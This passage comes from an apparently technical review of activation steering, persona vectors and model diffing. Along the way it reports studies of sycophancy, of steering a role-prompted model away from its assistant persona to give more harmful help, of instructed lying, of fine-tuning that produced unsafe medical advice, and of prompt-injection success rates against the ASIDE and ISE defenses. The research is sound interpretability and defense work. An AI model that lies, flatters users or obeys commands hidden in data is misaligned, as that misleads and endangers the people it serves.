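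They also tried activation capping, which changes an activation only if it is too far from the assistant end. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold, then

h ← h − min(v·h − τ, 0) v.

With a threshold of 10, capping moves an activation at 4 along the axis to 10 and leaves one at 12 where it is. The amount added depends on the activation, so capping isn't a translation. Capping several layers reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

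These results fit the idea that each persona is a translation of the default assistant by its own vector, and that these vectors all lie in a small subspace. But they don't test it, because each role vector is an average over the same questions. The persona directions also explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in ordinary chat answers, so a rotation in the remaining dimensions could have gone unnoticed. Lu and colleagues think it is probably wrong to assume the assistant persona is a single linear direction.

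*Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the assistant with four assigned personas in Gemma-3-4B. Across the layers, the personas became more distinct from the assistant by gaining features for immersion in the role and for the particular character. Gaining these features would be a translation only if they were equally active on every token.

### Does the vector depend on the question?

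A translation must add the same vector whatever the user asks. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) came close to testing this with six occupational roles, including a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law. For each question, they subtracted the activation under the default prompt from the activation under the role prompt. For each role, they calculated one vector from questions in its own field and another from questions in the other roles' fields.

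The two vectors for a role were more similar to each other than to other roles' vectors. So part of the change doesn't depend on the subject, as expected under a translation, but a pure translation would make the two vectors equal, which is a much stronger condition. Repeated extractions of a role's vector, with random sampling at the standard temperature of 1, had average cosines of 0.91 to 0.98. But every extraction used the same questions, so these high cosines show only that the averages were precise.

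The vectors were about equally reproducible in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but they steered Qwen more effectively. Adding a role's vector during generation raised the share of coherent answers fully in the role by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen and 7.0 in Llama. At best, the vector matched the role prompt in Qwen but did about 20 points worse than the prompt in Llama. In Llama, adding the average shift at a single layer and only to the answer's tokens therefore does not reproduce the prompt's full effect.

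### Do the effects of persona and task add?

A prompt such as "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book" sets a persona and a task together. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested whether their effects add. For each pair, Xu recorded activations under four prompts: a baseline persona with a baseline task (BB), the new persona with the baseline task (XB), the baseline persona with the new task (BY), and the new persona with the new task (XY). The effect of the persona alone is Δ_X = h_XB − h_BB, that of the task alone is Δ_Y = h_BY − h_BB, and their combined effect is Δ_XY = h_XY − h_BB. The interaction is whatever remains:

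Inter = Δ_XY − Δ_X − Δ_Y = (h_XY − h_BY) − (h_XB − h_BB).

If the persona adds a fixed vector v to every activation, both brackets equal v and the interaction is zero. If it instead rotates every activation by R, the brackets are Rh_BY − h_BY and Rh_BB − h_BB, so

Inter = (R − I)Δ_Y.

A rotation would therefore produce an interaction that depends on the task in a predictable way.

In the small model Gemma-2-2B, at layer 14, the combined effect had a median cosine of 0.874 with the sum of the separate effects at the last token of the prompt, and 0.935 at the first token of the answer. The interaction can still be substantial at cosines this high. If the cosine is c, the interaction must be at least √(1 − c²) times as long as the combined effect, or 49% and 35% of its length here. With longer persona descriptions and more varied tasks, the cosines fell to 0.818 and 0.875, which raised the minimums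 to 58% and 48%. The persona's effect was therefore not a constant vector, even at one position in one layer. Xu didn't check whether a rotation could predict the interaction, and at most six tasks would have been too few to fit one.

Xu also replaced the XY activation with the additive prediction, h_BB + Δ_X + Δ_Y, and used KL divergence (0 means no change) to measure how much the model's next ten predictions changed. The additive prediction worked very well in early layers and poorly in later ones. At the last prompt token, with the shorter personas, the median divergence rose from 0.0004 at layer 6 to 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18.

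However, the persona text was still in the prompt, so later layers could read it again through attention and correct a wrong activation. A check on longer answers suggests that this happened. Xu counted how often the answers contained words typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer:

| Condition | Answers with a typical word |
|---|---|
| Persona in the prompt | 16 of 24 |
| Additive prediction substituted | 14 of 24 |
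| Persona's effect subtracted | 15 of 24 |
| No persona in the prompt | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona's effect at that one position made almost no difference, so the additive prediction's good result is weak evidence that persona and task effects add.

Removing the persona text gives a more demanding test. Without any substitution, the median divergence from the full prompt's predictions was 3.05. Inserting the exact XY activation at the last prompt token reduced it only to 2.64, and the additive prediction reduced it to 2.84, about half as much. Even the exact activation hardly helped, so most of the persona's influence must come from other positions in the prompt. One vector at one position therefore can't replace a persona prompt, but the persona could still translate every token's activation, because Xu changed the activation of only one token.

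### The offset that a persona prompt leaves

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) give the most explicit account of a prompted persona as a shift in activations in *Gotta Catch them all*, a study of sycophancy. They presented Gemma-2-9B with 948 situations involving social pressure, each under a neutral prompt and three sycophantic personas. One persona agreed out of warmth, another flattered people to win approval, and the third gave in to avoid conflict. The three wrote similar answers. A judge model picked the right persona 58% of the time from five options, which were these three, the neutral one and an anti-sycophantic one.

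The raw activations looked almost identical too. Activations for two personas in the same situation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, as did activations for one persona in two situations, which suggests a large common mean. To remove it, Jain and colleagues subtracted the neutral activation for the same situation from each persona's activation. The differences clustered by persona, and an algorithm could find the clusters without labels, so each persona's change was similar enough across situations to be recognizable.

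Adding the flattering persona's average change to neutral activations, using only its eight main directions, recovered 98% of the behavioral shift. The figures were 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance, but both varied too widely between situations to be reliable.

The offset became a problem when Jain and colleagues applied a probe trained on the persona activations to new scenarios they had written without persona prompts. In each scenario, the situation encouraged one kind of sycophancy. For example, a vulnerable friend wanted reassurance, or a hostile colleague might retaliate.

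A three-way probe gives each class k a score, w_k·h + b_k, and picks the class with the highest score. If the persona prompts had moved all the training activations by δ relative to the new ones, each score for a new scenario would be off by w_k·δ, an error that is the same for every scenario but differs between classes. When these differences are large, the probe picks the same class every time, so it is right a third of the time on a balanced set.

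To remove the offset, Jain and colleagues standardized each set separately, subtracting its own mean from every coordinate and dividing by its own standard deviation. The table also shows new probes trained directly on scenarios without personas:

| Layer | Persona-trained probe, offset kept | Persona-trained probe, offset removed | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 35.0% | 45.0% | 96.7% |
| 18 | 35.0% | 58.3% | 96.7% |
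| 22 | 45.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| 26 | 33.3% | 65.0% | 100% |
| 30 | 33.3% | 63.3% | 100% |
| 34 | 35.0% | 63.3% | 100% |

A shift therefore explains much of the failure at layer 22 and less of it elsewhere. Jain and colleagues point out that their correction leaves any rotation or rescaling in place, which is consistent with the partial recovery. But dividing by the standard deviations does remove any separate rescaling of each coordinate, so the correction removed more than a shift. They don't report the accuracy after subtracting the means alone.

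A rotation is only one possible reason for the remaining gap. The directions separating the three kinds of sycophancy were almost perpendicular between the two sets, with cosines of just 0.08 to 0.12. But the new scenarios differed from the old ones in content and format as well as in lacking a persona. A friend who needs comfort and an instruction to be warm may produce similar answers for different reasons, in which case their directions would differ even without a rotation. With only 20 new scenarios per class, noise would also lower the cosines. A better test would use the same pressured scenarios with and without a persona prompt, which would give the pairs that a Procrustes fit requires.

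A constant change in one layer can also turn a direction in later layers. Yang and colleagues found that the true–false direction reversed when a model was instructed to lie, and also when the prompt only gave it a role and a goal, such as a salesperson trying to earn commissions. In the experiments with explicit instructions, they replaced the outputs of a few attention heads in an honest run with those heads' average outputs from lying runs. As they replaced more heads, the model lied more and the direction turned further. Because the inserted outputs were averages, the turn didn't require those heads to treat each statement differently.

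Part of the reversal may reflect the answer the model is about to give. A lying model answers "False" to true statements, so if late layers mostly represent the answer, the true–false direction will reverse even though the direction for the answer "True" hasn't moved.

### The assistant persona in 31 languages

The most direct study of personas and cross-lingual alignment together is *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026). They translated 30 of Lu and colleagues' roles and 50 of the questions into 30 languages, then extracted a separate Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B for English and each of the other languages. Using fewer roles and questions barely changed the English axis, which had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original.

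If each language only added a constant offset to activations, the assistant persona axis would be the same in every language. Instead, its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, with an average of 0.743. Two separate extractions of the same axis had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. Correcting for this noise raises the cosine between the Swahili and English axes only to about 0.41, an angle of 66 degrees. A language offset alone therefore can't explain how the axis differs between languages.

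The axes differed more for languages with less text on the web. Yoo and colleagues found the same pattern with a second method, which contrasted the assistant with five roles very unlike it. The vector lengths in the table come from that method:

| Amount of web text | Average cosine with English axis | Length of persona vector | Role answers fully in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (11 languages) | 0.846 | 17.47 | 82% |
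| Medium (10 languages) | 0.777 | 13.12 | 68% |
| Low (9 languages) | 0.577 | 8.85 | 38% |

The average length fell by half, which no combination of a rotation and a shift can explain. Typical activations also differ in length between languages, so a scale factor for each language would help, but Yoo and colleagues found that this difference explained only part of the trend.

The model played roles less convincingly in languages it knew less well (last column), so another possible explanation is that the assistant and the other characters really were more alike in those languages. The trends remained when Yoo and colleagues included all the answers, which rules out a bias from filtering but not a difference in the role-play itself. Tokenization also seems to matter, since languages that the model splits into more tokens had lower cosines even after accounting for the amount of web text.

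Chinese is an exception, even though it has plenty of web text. Its axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one and averaged 0.51 with the axes of the other languages. Those axes averaged 0.79 with each other. The Chinese axis was also the longest, at 28.25 versus 23.17 for English. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese assistant may include an element of rule-following that the English one lacks. If so, the persona itself differs, and we shouldn't expect any change of coordinates to match the two axes.

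The default assistant's position along the English axis also changed. In all 30 other languages, it fell below the threshold that Lu and colleagues' capping method uses for English, so the method would alter even the model's ordinary behavior. New thresholds would fix this part of the problem, just as they fix a probe after a shift.

The English axis still worked for steering in other languages. Yoo and colleagues prompted the model to play an amoral character, then gave it harmful requests in nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear, useful help 51.1% of the time. Strong steering toward the assistant reduced this to 22.9%, and each language's own axis did little better than the English one. Steering away from the assistant produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help with the language's own axis than with the English axis. That gap is small, but so was the overall effect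 of steering away, which raised the rate to only 57.7% at one of the strengths tested. Yoo and colleagues didn't try axes from other languages on English.

Yoo and colleagues compared directions, lengths and positions but didn't fit a rotation between languages. They cite a finding by Xinpeng Wang and others that refusal directions are nearly parallel across 14 languages. If that also holds in Qwen3-32B, a rotation that turned the assistant axis by 66 degrees would have to leave the refusal direction almost unchanged. This is possible in thousands of dimensions, but it would mean that changing the language turns the directions for some concepts much more than others.

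There is still some reason to try a rotation. In Ahmad and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's verdicts on Arabic claims scored 0.523, barely better than guessing, although a probe on the same activations scored 0.871. A rotation and a shift raised the model's own score to 0.841. To try the same method on personas, one could fit a rotation on neutral sentences in English and Swahili, then apply it to the English assistant axis. If a rotation explains the difference between the English and Swahili axes, this should raise their cosine from 0.378 to about 0.93, the most that the noise in the two axes allows.

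## Does steering by rotation work better than steering by addition?

Engineers usually steer a model by adding a vector to its activations. Since 2025, several groups have argued for rotating the activations instead, because the model normalizes each activation just before a layer uses it.

### Why direction matters more than length

Most current models normalize activations with a step called RMSNorm, which Vu and Nguyen write as

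Norm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h).

RMS(h) is the root mean square of the activation's coordinates, and g holds the learned gains. If h doubles in length, RMS(h) doubles too, so the result stays the same. The attention and MLP steps therefore receive an activation's direction but not its length.

Suppose we add a steering vector of length 20 to an activation of length 100, at right angles to it. The sum has length √(100² + 20²), or about 102, so the activation grows by 2%. It also turns toward the steering vector by arctan(20/100), or 11.3 degrees. Normalization then removes the extra 2%, leaving only the rotation.

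Addition is therefore already a way of turning activations, but the angle depends on the activation. The same vector of length 20 has these effects:

| Activation before steering | Turn | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Length 50, at 90° to the vector | 21.8° | +8% |
| Length 100, at 90° | 11.3° | +2% |
| Length 200, at 90° | 5.7° | +0.5% |
| Length 100, at 60° | 8.9° | +11% |
| Length 100, at 120° | 10.9° | −8% |

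How much the angle varies depends partly on the model. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured activation lengths three quarters of the way through seven models. At the last token of a prompt, the standard deviation of the lengths was 6% to 9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. Adding the same steering vector can therefore turn some of Gemma's activations much further than others.

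They also checked whether an activation's length carries information about concepts, by training probes on raw activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on length alone. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 92.5% with raw activations, 92.4% with scaled activations and 53.4% with length alone. For truthfulness, the accuracies were 81.6%, 81.1% and 53.8%. Results for the other models and concepts were similar, so these concepts seem to be encoded almost entirely in an activation's direction.

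Length still has an indirect effect. A layer that receives Norm(h) adds the same vector u to the residual stream whatever the length of h, so u turns a long activation less than a short one. If u has length 20 and is at right angles to h, it turns an activation of length 100 by 11.3 degrees but one of length 120 by only 9.5. Steering that lengthens an activation therefore makes it harder for later layers to turn.

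### Turning activations to a target angle

Vu and Nguyen's Angular Steering turns activations within one fixed plane, in five steps:

1. At each normalization step in the model, calculate a difference in means between texts that show a behavior and texts that don't.
2. Keep the direction with the highest average cosine similarity to all the others, and scale it to length 1. Call it b₁.
3. Find the main direction along which these candidates vary, remove its component along b₁, and scale what is left to length 1. Call it b₂. The steering plane contains b₁ and b₂.
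4. Project an activation h onto the plane, which gives p = (b₁·h)b₁ + (b₂·h)b₂.
5. Replace p with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle θ from b₁:

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂).

The part of h outside the plane doesn't change, and the part inside keeps its length, so the whole activation keeps its length. Vu and Nguyen apply the formula to the normalized copy of the activation that each attention or MLP step receives, so the rotation changes the residual stream only through what those steps add to it.

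Sending every activation to the same angle erases differences within the plane, which no rotation of the space can do. Suppose two activations have in-plane coordinates (3, 4) and (0, 5), and the target angle is 0. Both have length 5 in the plane, so both move to (5, 0). An activation at (−3, −4), directly opposite the first, also moves to (5, 0).

An adaptive version rotates only the activations with a positive component along b₁, so it would move (3, 4) but not (−3, −4). With this version, two 3-billion-parameter models still wrote coherent text at angles where the original version often made them produce nonsense, perhaps partly because the adaptive version erases fewer differences between activations.

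### What three later methods change

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, drop the fixed plane. Each activation turns in the plane that contains both the activation and a target direction μ. If ĥ is the activation scaled to length 1 and θ is its angle from μ, the new direction is

ĥ′ = [sin((1 − t)θ) ĥ + sin(tθ) μ] / sin θ,

and the method then restores the original length. The number t is the share of the angle to cover, so an activation 80 degrees from μ turns by 20 degrees when t is ¼. A gate sets t separately for each activation. When the target is truthfulness, t is 0 for activations that already lean far enough toward μ, and it grows as they lean the other way.

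This isn't a rotation of the space either. If two activations of equal length are at right angles to each other and to μ, turning both 45 degrees toward μ shrinks the angle between them from 90 degrees to 60. A rotation would have kept it at 90. Addition can have the same effect on the directions that later layers receive. If we add a vector along μ that is as long as the activations, the sums are also 60 degrees apart.

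*Selective Steering* does use a true rotation. It multiplies every activation by the same matrix R, which turns the in-plane part by a fixed angle instead of to a target. For example, a quarter turn moves (3, 4) to (−4, 3) and (0, 5) to (−5, 0), and the distance between them stays the same. The method steers only the layers where the average activations of the two contrasting classes have opposite signs along b₁.

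Angular Steering's formula preserves activation lengths, because the in-plane part keeps its length and stays at right angles to the rest, so by Pythagoras' theorem the total length is unchanged. The paper mistakenly claims otherwise, and uses that claim as part of its motivation for this design. Its fluency results are still good. In eight models, the design kept perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text) below the paper's threshold at every angle, while Angular Steering often exceeded it in small models. But the design changed both the type of rotation and the choice of layers, so the improvement may have little to do with rotation.

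Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, change where an activation ends up. Their method, COAST, fixes the activation's length and its final cosine with the target direction d. Many points satisfy both conditions. On a globe with d at the north pole, they would form a line of latitude. Turning straight toward d, as Spherical Steering does, means traveling due north until reaching that line. COAST instead looks for the point x on the line with the smallest value of

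(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h),

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. Moving along directions in which ordinary activations are large therefore costs more. If every direction cost the same, the best route would be due north.

COAST's advantage over the direct route was very small. Averaged over steering strengths, the two differed by at most 0.33 percentage points in accuracy on six general tests, in each of four models. Aparin and Gaintseva also found that the direct route was hard to beat. When they moved steered activations sideways, keeping the length and the cosine with the target fixed, perplexity nearly always rose. (They used random directions, directions of high variance and directions for other concepts, and didn't search for the least harmful ones.)

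### Does turning beat adding?

You and colleagues report some of the largest gains for rotation. They tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two of the methods they compared it with were additive. CAA adds a difference-in-means vector, and ITI adds vectors at attention heads selected with probes. The open-ended score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers.

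| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended | Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2 | 48.2 | 39.2 | 74.4 |
| CAA | 40.5 | 49.7 | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| ITI | 42.0 | 40.3 | 43.1 | 67.8 |
| Spherical Steering | 53.2 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 77.8 |

In Qwen, the addition methods, CAA and ITI, made at least 99% of the open-ended answers truthful, but the informative share fell from 89% to about 68%. Spherical Steering made 88% truthful and kept 88% informative. CAA and ITI seem to have pushed the model toward safe, empty answers, which the gate in Spherical Steering may prevent by leaving many activations unchanged. The table compares gated rotation with ungated addition, so addition with a similar gate might close much of the gap.

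Vu and Nguyen made a closer comparison, in which rotation and addition both moved each activation within the plane containing it and the behavior's direction. They tuned the two methods separately and tested how well each controlled refusals in six models. The methods had the same score in 16 of 18 comparisons, and in the other two they differed by one or two prompts out of 104. We would expect this if addition already turns activations. Rotation was easier to tune because it needed one angle between 0 and 360 degrees, while addition needed an unbounded coefficient for each layer.

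Angular Steering bases its claim that the method keeps text fluent on a comparison between rotating in a fixed plane and rotating in the plane that contains the activation itself. For Gemma-2-9B, the average perplexity across angles was 2.2 in the fixed plane and 8.3 in the other. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average was higher in the fixed plane (8.8, against 3.7 in the other), although perplexity there changed much less from one angle to the next. Both conditions use rotation, so these results don't show whether it works better than addition.

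Aparin and Gaintseva ran the best-controlled test of whether steering by rotation works better than steering by addition. They steered seven models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, toward truthfulness, positive sentiment or less toxic language. Every method used the same difference-in-means direction s at the same layer.

They first added one fixed vector to every activation, with and without restoring the original length afterward. The two versions produce activations that point in the same directions, and both versions had nearly equal task scores and perplexities.

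They then compared two methods that bring every activation to the same cosine γ with s. One turns the activation and keeps its length, like Spherical Steering without the gate. The other adds as much of s as that activation needs. For an activation of length r with a starting cosine of c, the amount is

α = r(γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c).

With γ = 0.7, steering an activation of length 100 that is at right angles to s requires adding a vector of length 98, which makes the activation 40% longer. If the activation's cosine with s is already 0.2, the added vector only has to be 76 long.

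At low strengths, rotation and addition performed about equally. At high strengths, length-preserving rotation caused much higher perplexity on ordinary text than addition did, and lower accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The two methods' effects on the target concept were similar on average. Making the rotated activations 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 at γ = 0.7 and changed task scores by no more than about 2.5 points. Rotation's one advantage was that it reached the highest task score of any method at the moderate setting of γ = 0.5.

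Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation of fixed length has less room for other information when the target concept takes up a large part of it. The example with γ = 0.7 supports this, since keeping the length at 100 shrinks everything at right angles to s to 71% of its original size, while addition leaves it at full size. The next layer receives the same direction either way and adds the same output, and that output outweighs the shrunken content more easily. But this can't be the whole explanation, because restoring the length made almost no difference when Aparin and Gaintseva added a fixed vector.

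The additive method that did well at high strengths adds an amount that depends on the activation, so it isn't a translation. This comparison is therefore evidence for turning each activation by the appropriate angle and letting its length grow, and it doesn't show that a constant shift works better than a rotation.

Other results are more favorable to keeping the length fixed. In a test of safety steering, *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) replaced a spherical turn with a matched additive update, and the score for handling harmful prompts fell. Nguyen and colleagues found that COAST kept accuracy up to 20 points higher than plain addition at the same steering success. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) adds a vector to each activation, then restores the activation's length and limits its component along that vector. This consistently improved fluency, but the paper tested the two corrections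 only together, so the benefit may not come from restoring the length.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the quantity that COAST minimizes. In Qwen2.5-14B, its correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six tests. However, the data points came from different steering strengths. Stronger steering moves activations further and also causes more errors, so almost any measure of distance would probably have correlated with accuracy.

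### The sycophancy test

Angular Steering did much worse in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026, not the team that introduced persona vectors). The researchers tested three models on three sets of questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it matched the user's suggestion and as honest if it matched the answer the model had given without a suggestion.

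The table shows each method's largest change at any strength, in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations. The last column shows the rank correlation between steering strength and effect, which is 1 if the effect always grows with strength.

| Method | Honesty raised by | Sycophancy lowered by | Sycophancy raised by | Correlation with strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angular Steering | 2.2 | 2.0 | 13.2 | −0.29 |
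| Addition (CAA) | 8.2 | 13.2 | 11.4 | −0.12 |
| Examples in the prompt | 11.7 | 13.4 | 5.0 | 0.46 |
| Scaling (their method) | 13.5 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 0.92 |

Angular Steering was slightly better than addition at making models more sycophantic but hardly made them more honest. Neither method gave reliable control, since turning up the strength often had the opposite of the intended effect.

On one set of questions, Gemma-2-9B gave honest answers 39.0% of the time without steering, 12.2% after its activations were rotated by +90 degrees, and 14.6% after −90 degrees. At 0 degrees, its scores matched those of the unsteered model, which suggests that Chen and colleagues rotated activations by a fixed angle rather than to a target angle. If so, the opposite rotations may have had similar effects because an activation lying mostly along b₁ loses nearly all of that component in either case. But rotating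 by only −30 degrees reduced honesty even further, to 3.7%, so something else must have contributed.

The best method in the table was neither a translation nor a rotation. Chen and colleagues took the differences between activations on sycophantic and honest prompts and found the 100 or 150 main directions along which these differences varied. With μ as the mean difference, they split h − μ into a part p along those directions and a remainder q, and calculated

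h′ = μ + β²p + βq.

At β = 1.5, the method multiplies p by 2.25 and q by 1.5. This is an affine map whose matrix stretches some directions more than others.

One of their variants multiplies p by β^1.5 and q by β^0.5. Apart from the effect of μ, its activations point in the same directions as the main version's, but they are shorter when β is above 1 and longer when β is below 1. If only direction mattered, the two should steer about equally well. The variant raised honesty by only 7.3 points, and its correlation with strength was 0.48. Length seems to matter here too, although the main version's lead may partly come from picking the best of several designs.

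An affine map can also be learned from examples. Vu and Nguyen mention a 2024 method by Singh and others that learns a linear transformation from one concept to another, but none of these comparisons included it.

### A rotation built into the model

The methods above steer a finished model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds a rotation into the model and then trains it, to help it distinguish instructions from data, such as an email it should summarize without obeying any commands hidden in it.

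ASIDE rotates each data token's vector by 90 degrees before the first layer. It splits the coordinates into pairs and maps each pair (a, b) to (−b, a). Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors. The same matrix applies to every data token, so this is a true rotation.

Its rival, ISE, adds one learned vector to every data token, which is a translation. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models with each method, using about 52,000 ordinary instructions and no examples of attacks. They also trained a plain version that marked data only with special tokens and an explanation in the prompt. The table gives the average share of hidden commands that succeeded on four tests, so lower is better:

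| Test | Plain version | Learned offset | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| BIPIA, code | 15% | 15% | 9% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 46% | 46% | 28% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 51% | 36% |

Probes suggest why the rotation worked better. In Llama 3.1 8B, both methods let a probe separate instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the start. In later layers, the probe's accuracy fell to roughly the level of the plain version with the offset, but remained the highest of all with the rotation. The rotated model also relied on the rotation to tell data from instructions. It obeyed hidden commands almost twice as often when Zverev and colleagues gave those commands ordinary instruction vectors.

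The rotation didn't always work better. When users themselves tried to make the model break its instructions, the offset did better in Qwen3 8B on three of four tests. The methods may also differ in how far they move a token's vector. A 90-degree turn moves every vector by 1.41 times its own length, while training can keep the learned offset small. Comparing the turn with a fixed offset of the same size would show whether the benefit comes from the rotation itself.

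ASIDE's models also had three rounds of training in which they could learn to use the rotation. A rotation can therefore be a good way to mark tokens in a new design, even if models never represent personas with rotations.

### What successful steering says about personas

Successful steering doesn't show how prompts or training change activations. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, for example, adding one fixed vector, which is exactly a translation, had almost the same effect on behavior as adding the vector and then restoring each activation's length, which is not a translation.

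Engineers also want a steering method to be easy to tune, to leave unrelated activations unchanged and to keep the text fluent. These goals may not apply to training. A gate that skips most tokens helps with all three, but it would be a poor description of a persona that affects every token.

The two kinds of "turning" would also produce different measurements. If a persona prompt turned every activation toward one direction, as Spherical Steering does, a Procrustes fit could be poor even though each activation had turned. In the example with two activations at right angles, this turning reduces the distance between them by 29%. Comparing the distances between activations with and without the prompt would therefore detect such a change without any steering.

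## What does the answer change for comparing a model before and after training?

Model diffing means comparing the internals of two versions of a model to find out what training changed. Each method relies on an assumption about how the activations moved. If that assumption is wrong, the method can show a difference between models that behave identically, or miss a change that matters.

### Subtracting activations

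The simplest method gives both models the same text and subtracts the old activations from the new ones. This assumes that the two models share coordinates. Suppose instead that training rotated the residual stream by R and rotated all the weights to match. The models would behave identically, but subtraction would give Rh − h. If R turned h by only five degrees, this difference would be 8.7% as long as h. Much of it could be the false shift that comes from turning the large common mean, which a researcher could easily mistake for a persona vector. (Mismatched chat templates also produce a false difference, as Nakamura showed.)

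For light fine-tuning, the assumption seems reasonable. A small 2026 experiment compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a LoRA version trained to give bad medical advice. It ran both models on the same questions and replaced the outputs of 17 attention heads in the bad model with the original model's outputs. A judge model rated 27 of 36 answers safe, compared with 3 before the replacement and 30 for the original model. The repaired model still answered every question correctly on an easy science test. If training had rotated the coordinates far, the inserted outputs would have pointed in the wrong directions for the later layers, and the answers should have been worse. The experiment didn't include a fully fine-tuned model, whose coordinates could drift further.

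### Reading the mean difference

Averaging the differences over many texts gives the best-fitting shift. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how much this average can reveal. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, works as follows:

1. Run both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
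2. At the middle layer, average the differences separately for each of the first five tokens.
3. Insert each average into a prompt that makes the model name whatever the vector represents, and record the likeliest words.
4. Add the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions.

One Qwen model developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Its mean difference produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added this difference while the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

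They tested 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including ones trained on false facts, bad advice or a game of hiding a secret word. An AI agent with these results and five chances to question the models identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 chances.

Narrow fine-tuning adds a consistent vector even on unrelated text, but it's less clear how much of the total change this vector explains. Averaging the difference over many texts can't answer this, because it removes whatever depends on context. In comments on the forum version of the work, the researchers nonetheless cited their average over 10,000 texts as evidence that the difference is mostly independent of context. Their better evidence is that the mean differences in one model became similar to each other after the first token, and that fully fine-tuned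 models showed the same effect as LoRA ones.

Minder and colleagues also tested what the vector does. With P as the projection onto the mean difference, they replaced each fine-tuned activation with

P h_old + (I − P) h_new.

Restoring the pre-fine-tuning value along one direction, while leaving everything else unchanged, made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. In the Qwen and Llama models it also improved predictions of ordinary text, which suggests that the change along this direction is a form of overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples share a theme, so a model can lower its loss by representing that theme everywhere.

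Gemma 3 1B was an exception, because restoring old values along unrelated control directions also hurt the model. The researchers attribute this to the two versions' representations diverging widely. If so, the shared-coordinates assumption may fail even for a fine-tuned model.

If there is no common shift, the method can detect little. For example, if training moves half of all activations by v and the other half by −v, the mean difference is zero, although every activation has moved. Varied training data produces a weaker version of this effect. Once the researchers mixed in as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. Broad chat training left few or no readable traces. An uninformative mean difference is therefore not evidence that training changed nothing, or even that it caused no common shift. Nakamura found a large common shift in chat models,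 and a shift can be large without pointing toward any particular topic.

### When the difference is not enough

The experiment on medical advice also tested the mean difference between its two models. It removed this direction from the bad model's activations and added it to the original model's, then had a judge rate 15 written answers in each condition:

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
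|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Original, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Original, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Bad model, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Removing the direction partly repaired the bad model. Adding it to the original model produced only one more unsafe answer than adding a random direction of the same length. On a multiple-choice test, however, adding the direction appeared to work completely. The original model's preference for safe answers fell from 25.1 to −0.2, while the random direction lowered it only to 19.9.

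These results come from 15 questions and one training run, so they are only suggestive. They also conflict with the finding by Nadaf and others that adding a vector caused widespread misalignment. The choice of vector may explain the conflict. Nadaf and others contrasted reckless speakers with careful ones, whereas the difference between two models includes everything that training changed. Drake and Eberstadt found that a persona direction made up at most a few percent of such a difference. So when steering with a mean difference fails, the cause could be the unrelated parts of the vector rather than a rotation.

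### Reusing a tool from the old model

Applying the old model's sparse autoencoder to the new model assumes that features have kept their directions. A large rotation breaks this assumption, as it did between McCann's separately trained models. A shift doesn't break it, but it changes each feature's activity (before the cutoff at zero) by the same amount on every token, as it does with a probe's score.

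An autoencoder trained before fine-tuning is therefore useful for finding out what a shift means. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. (This is a different team from the one that studied out-of-context reasoning.) They applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen on 44 test prompts. From the top 1,000, they selected the 10 that controlled misalignment best when used for steering.

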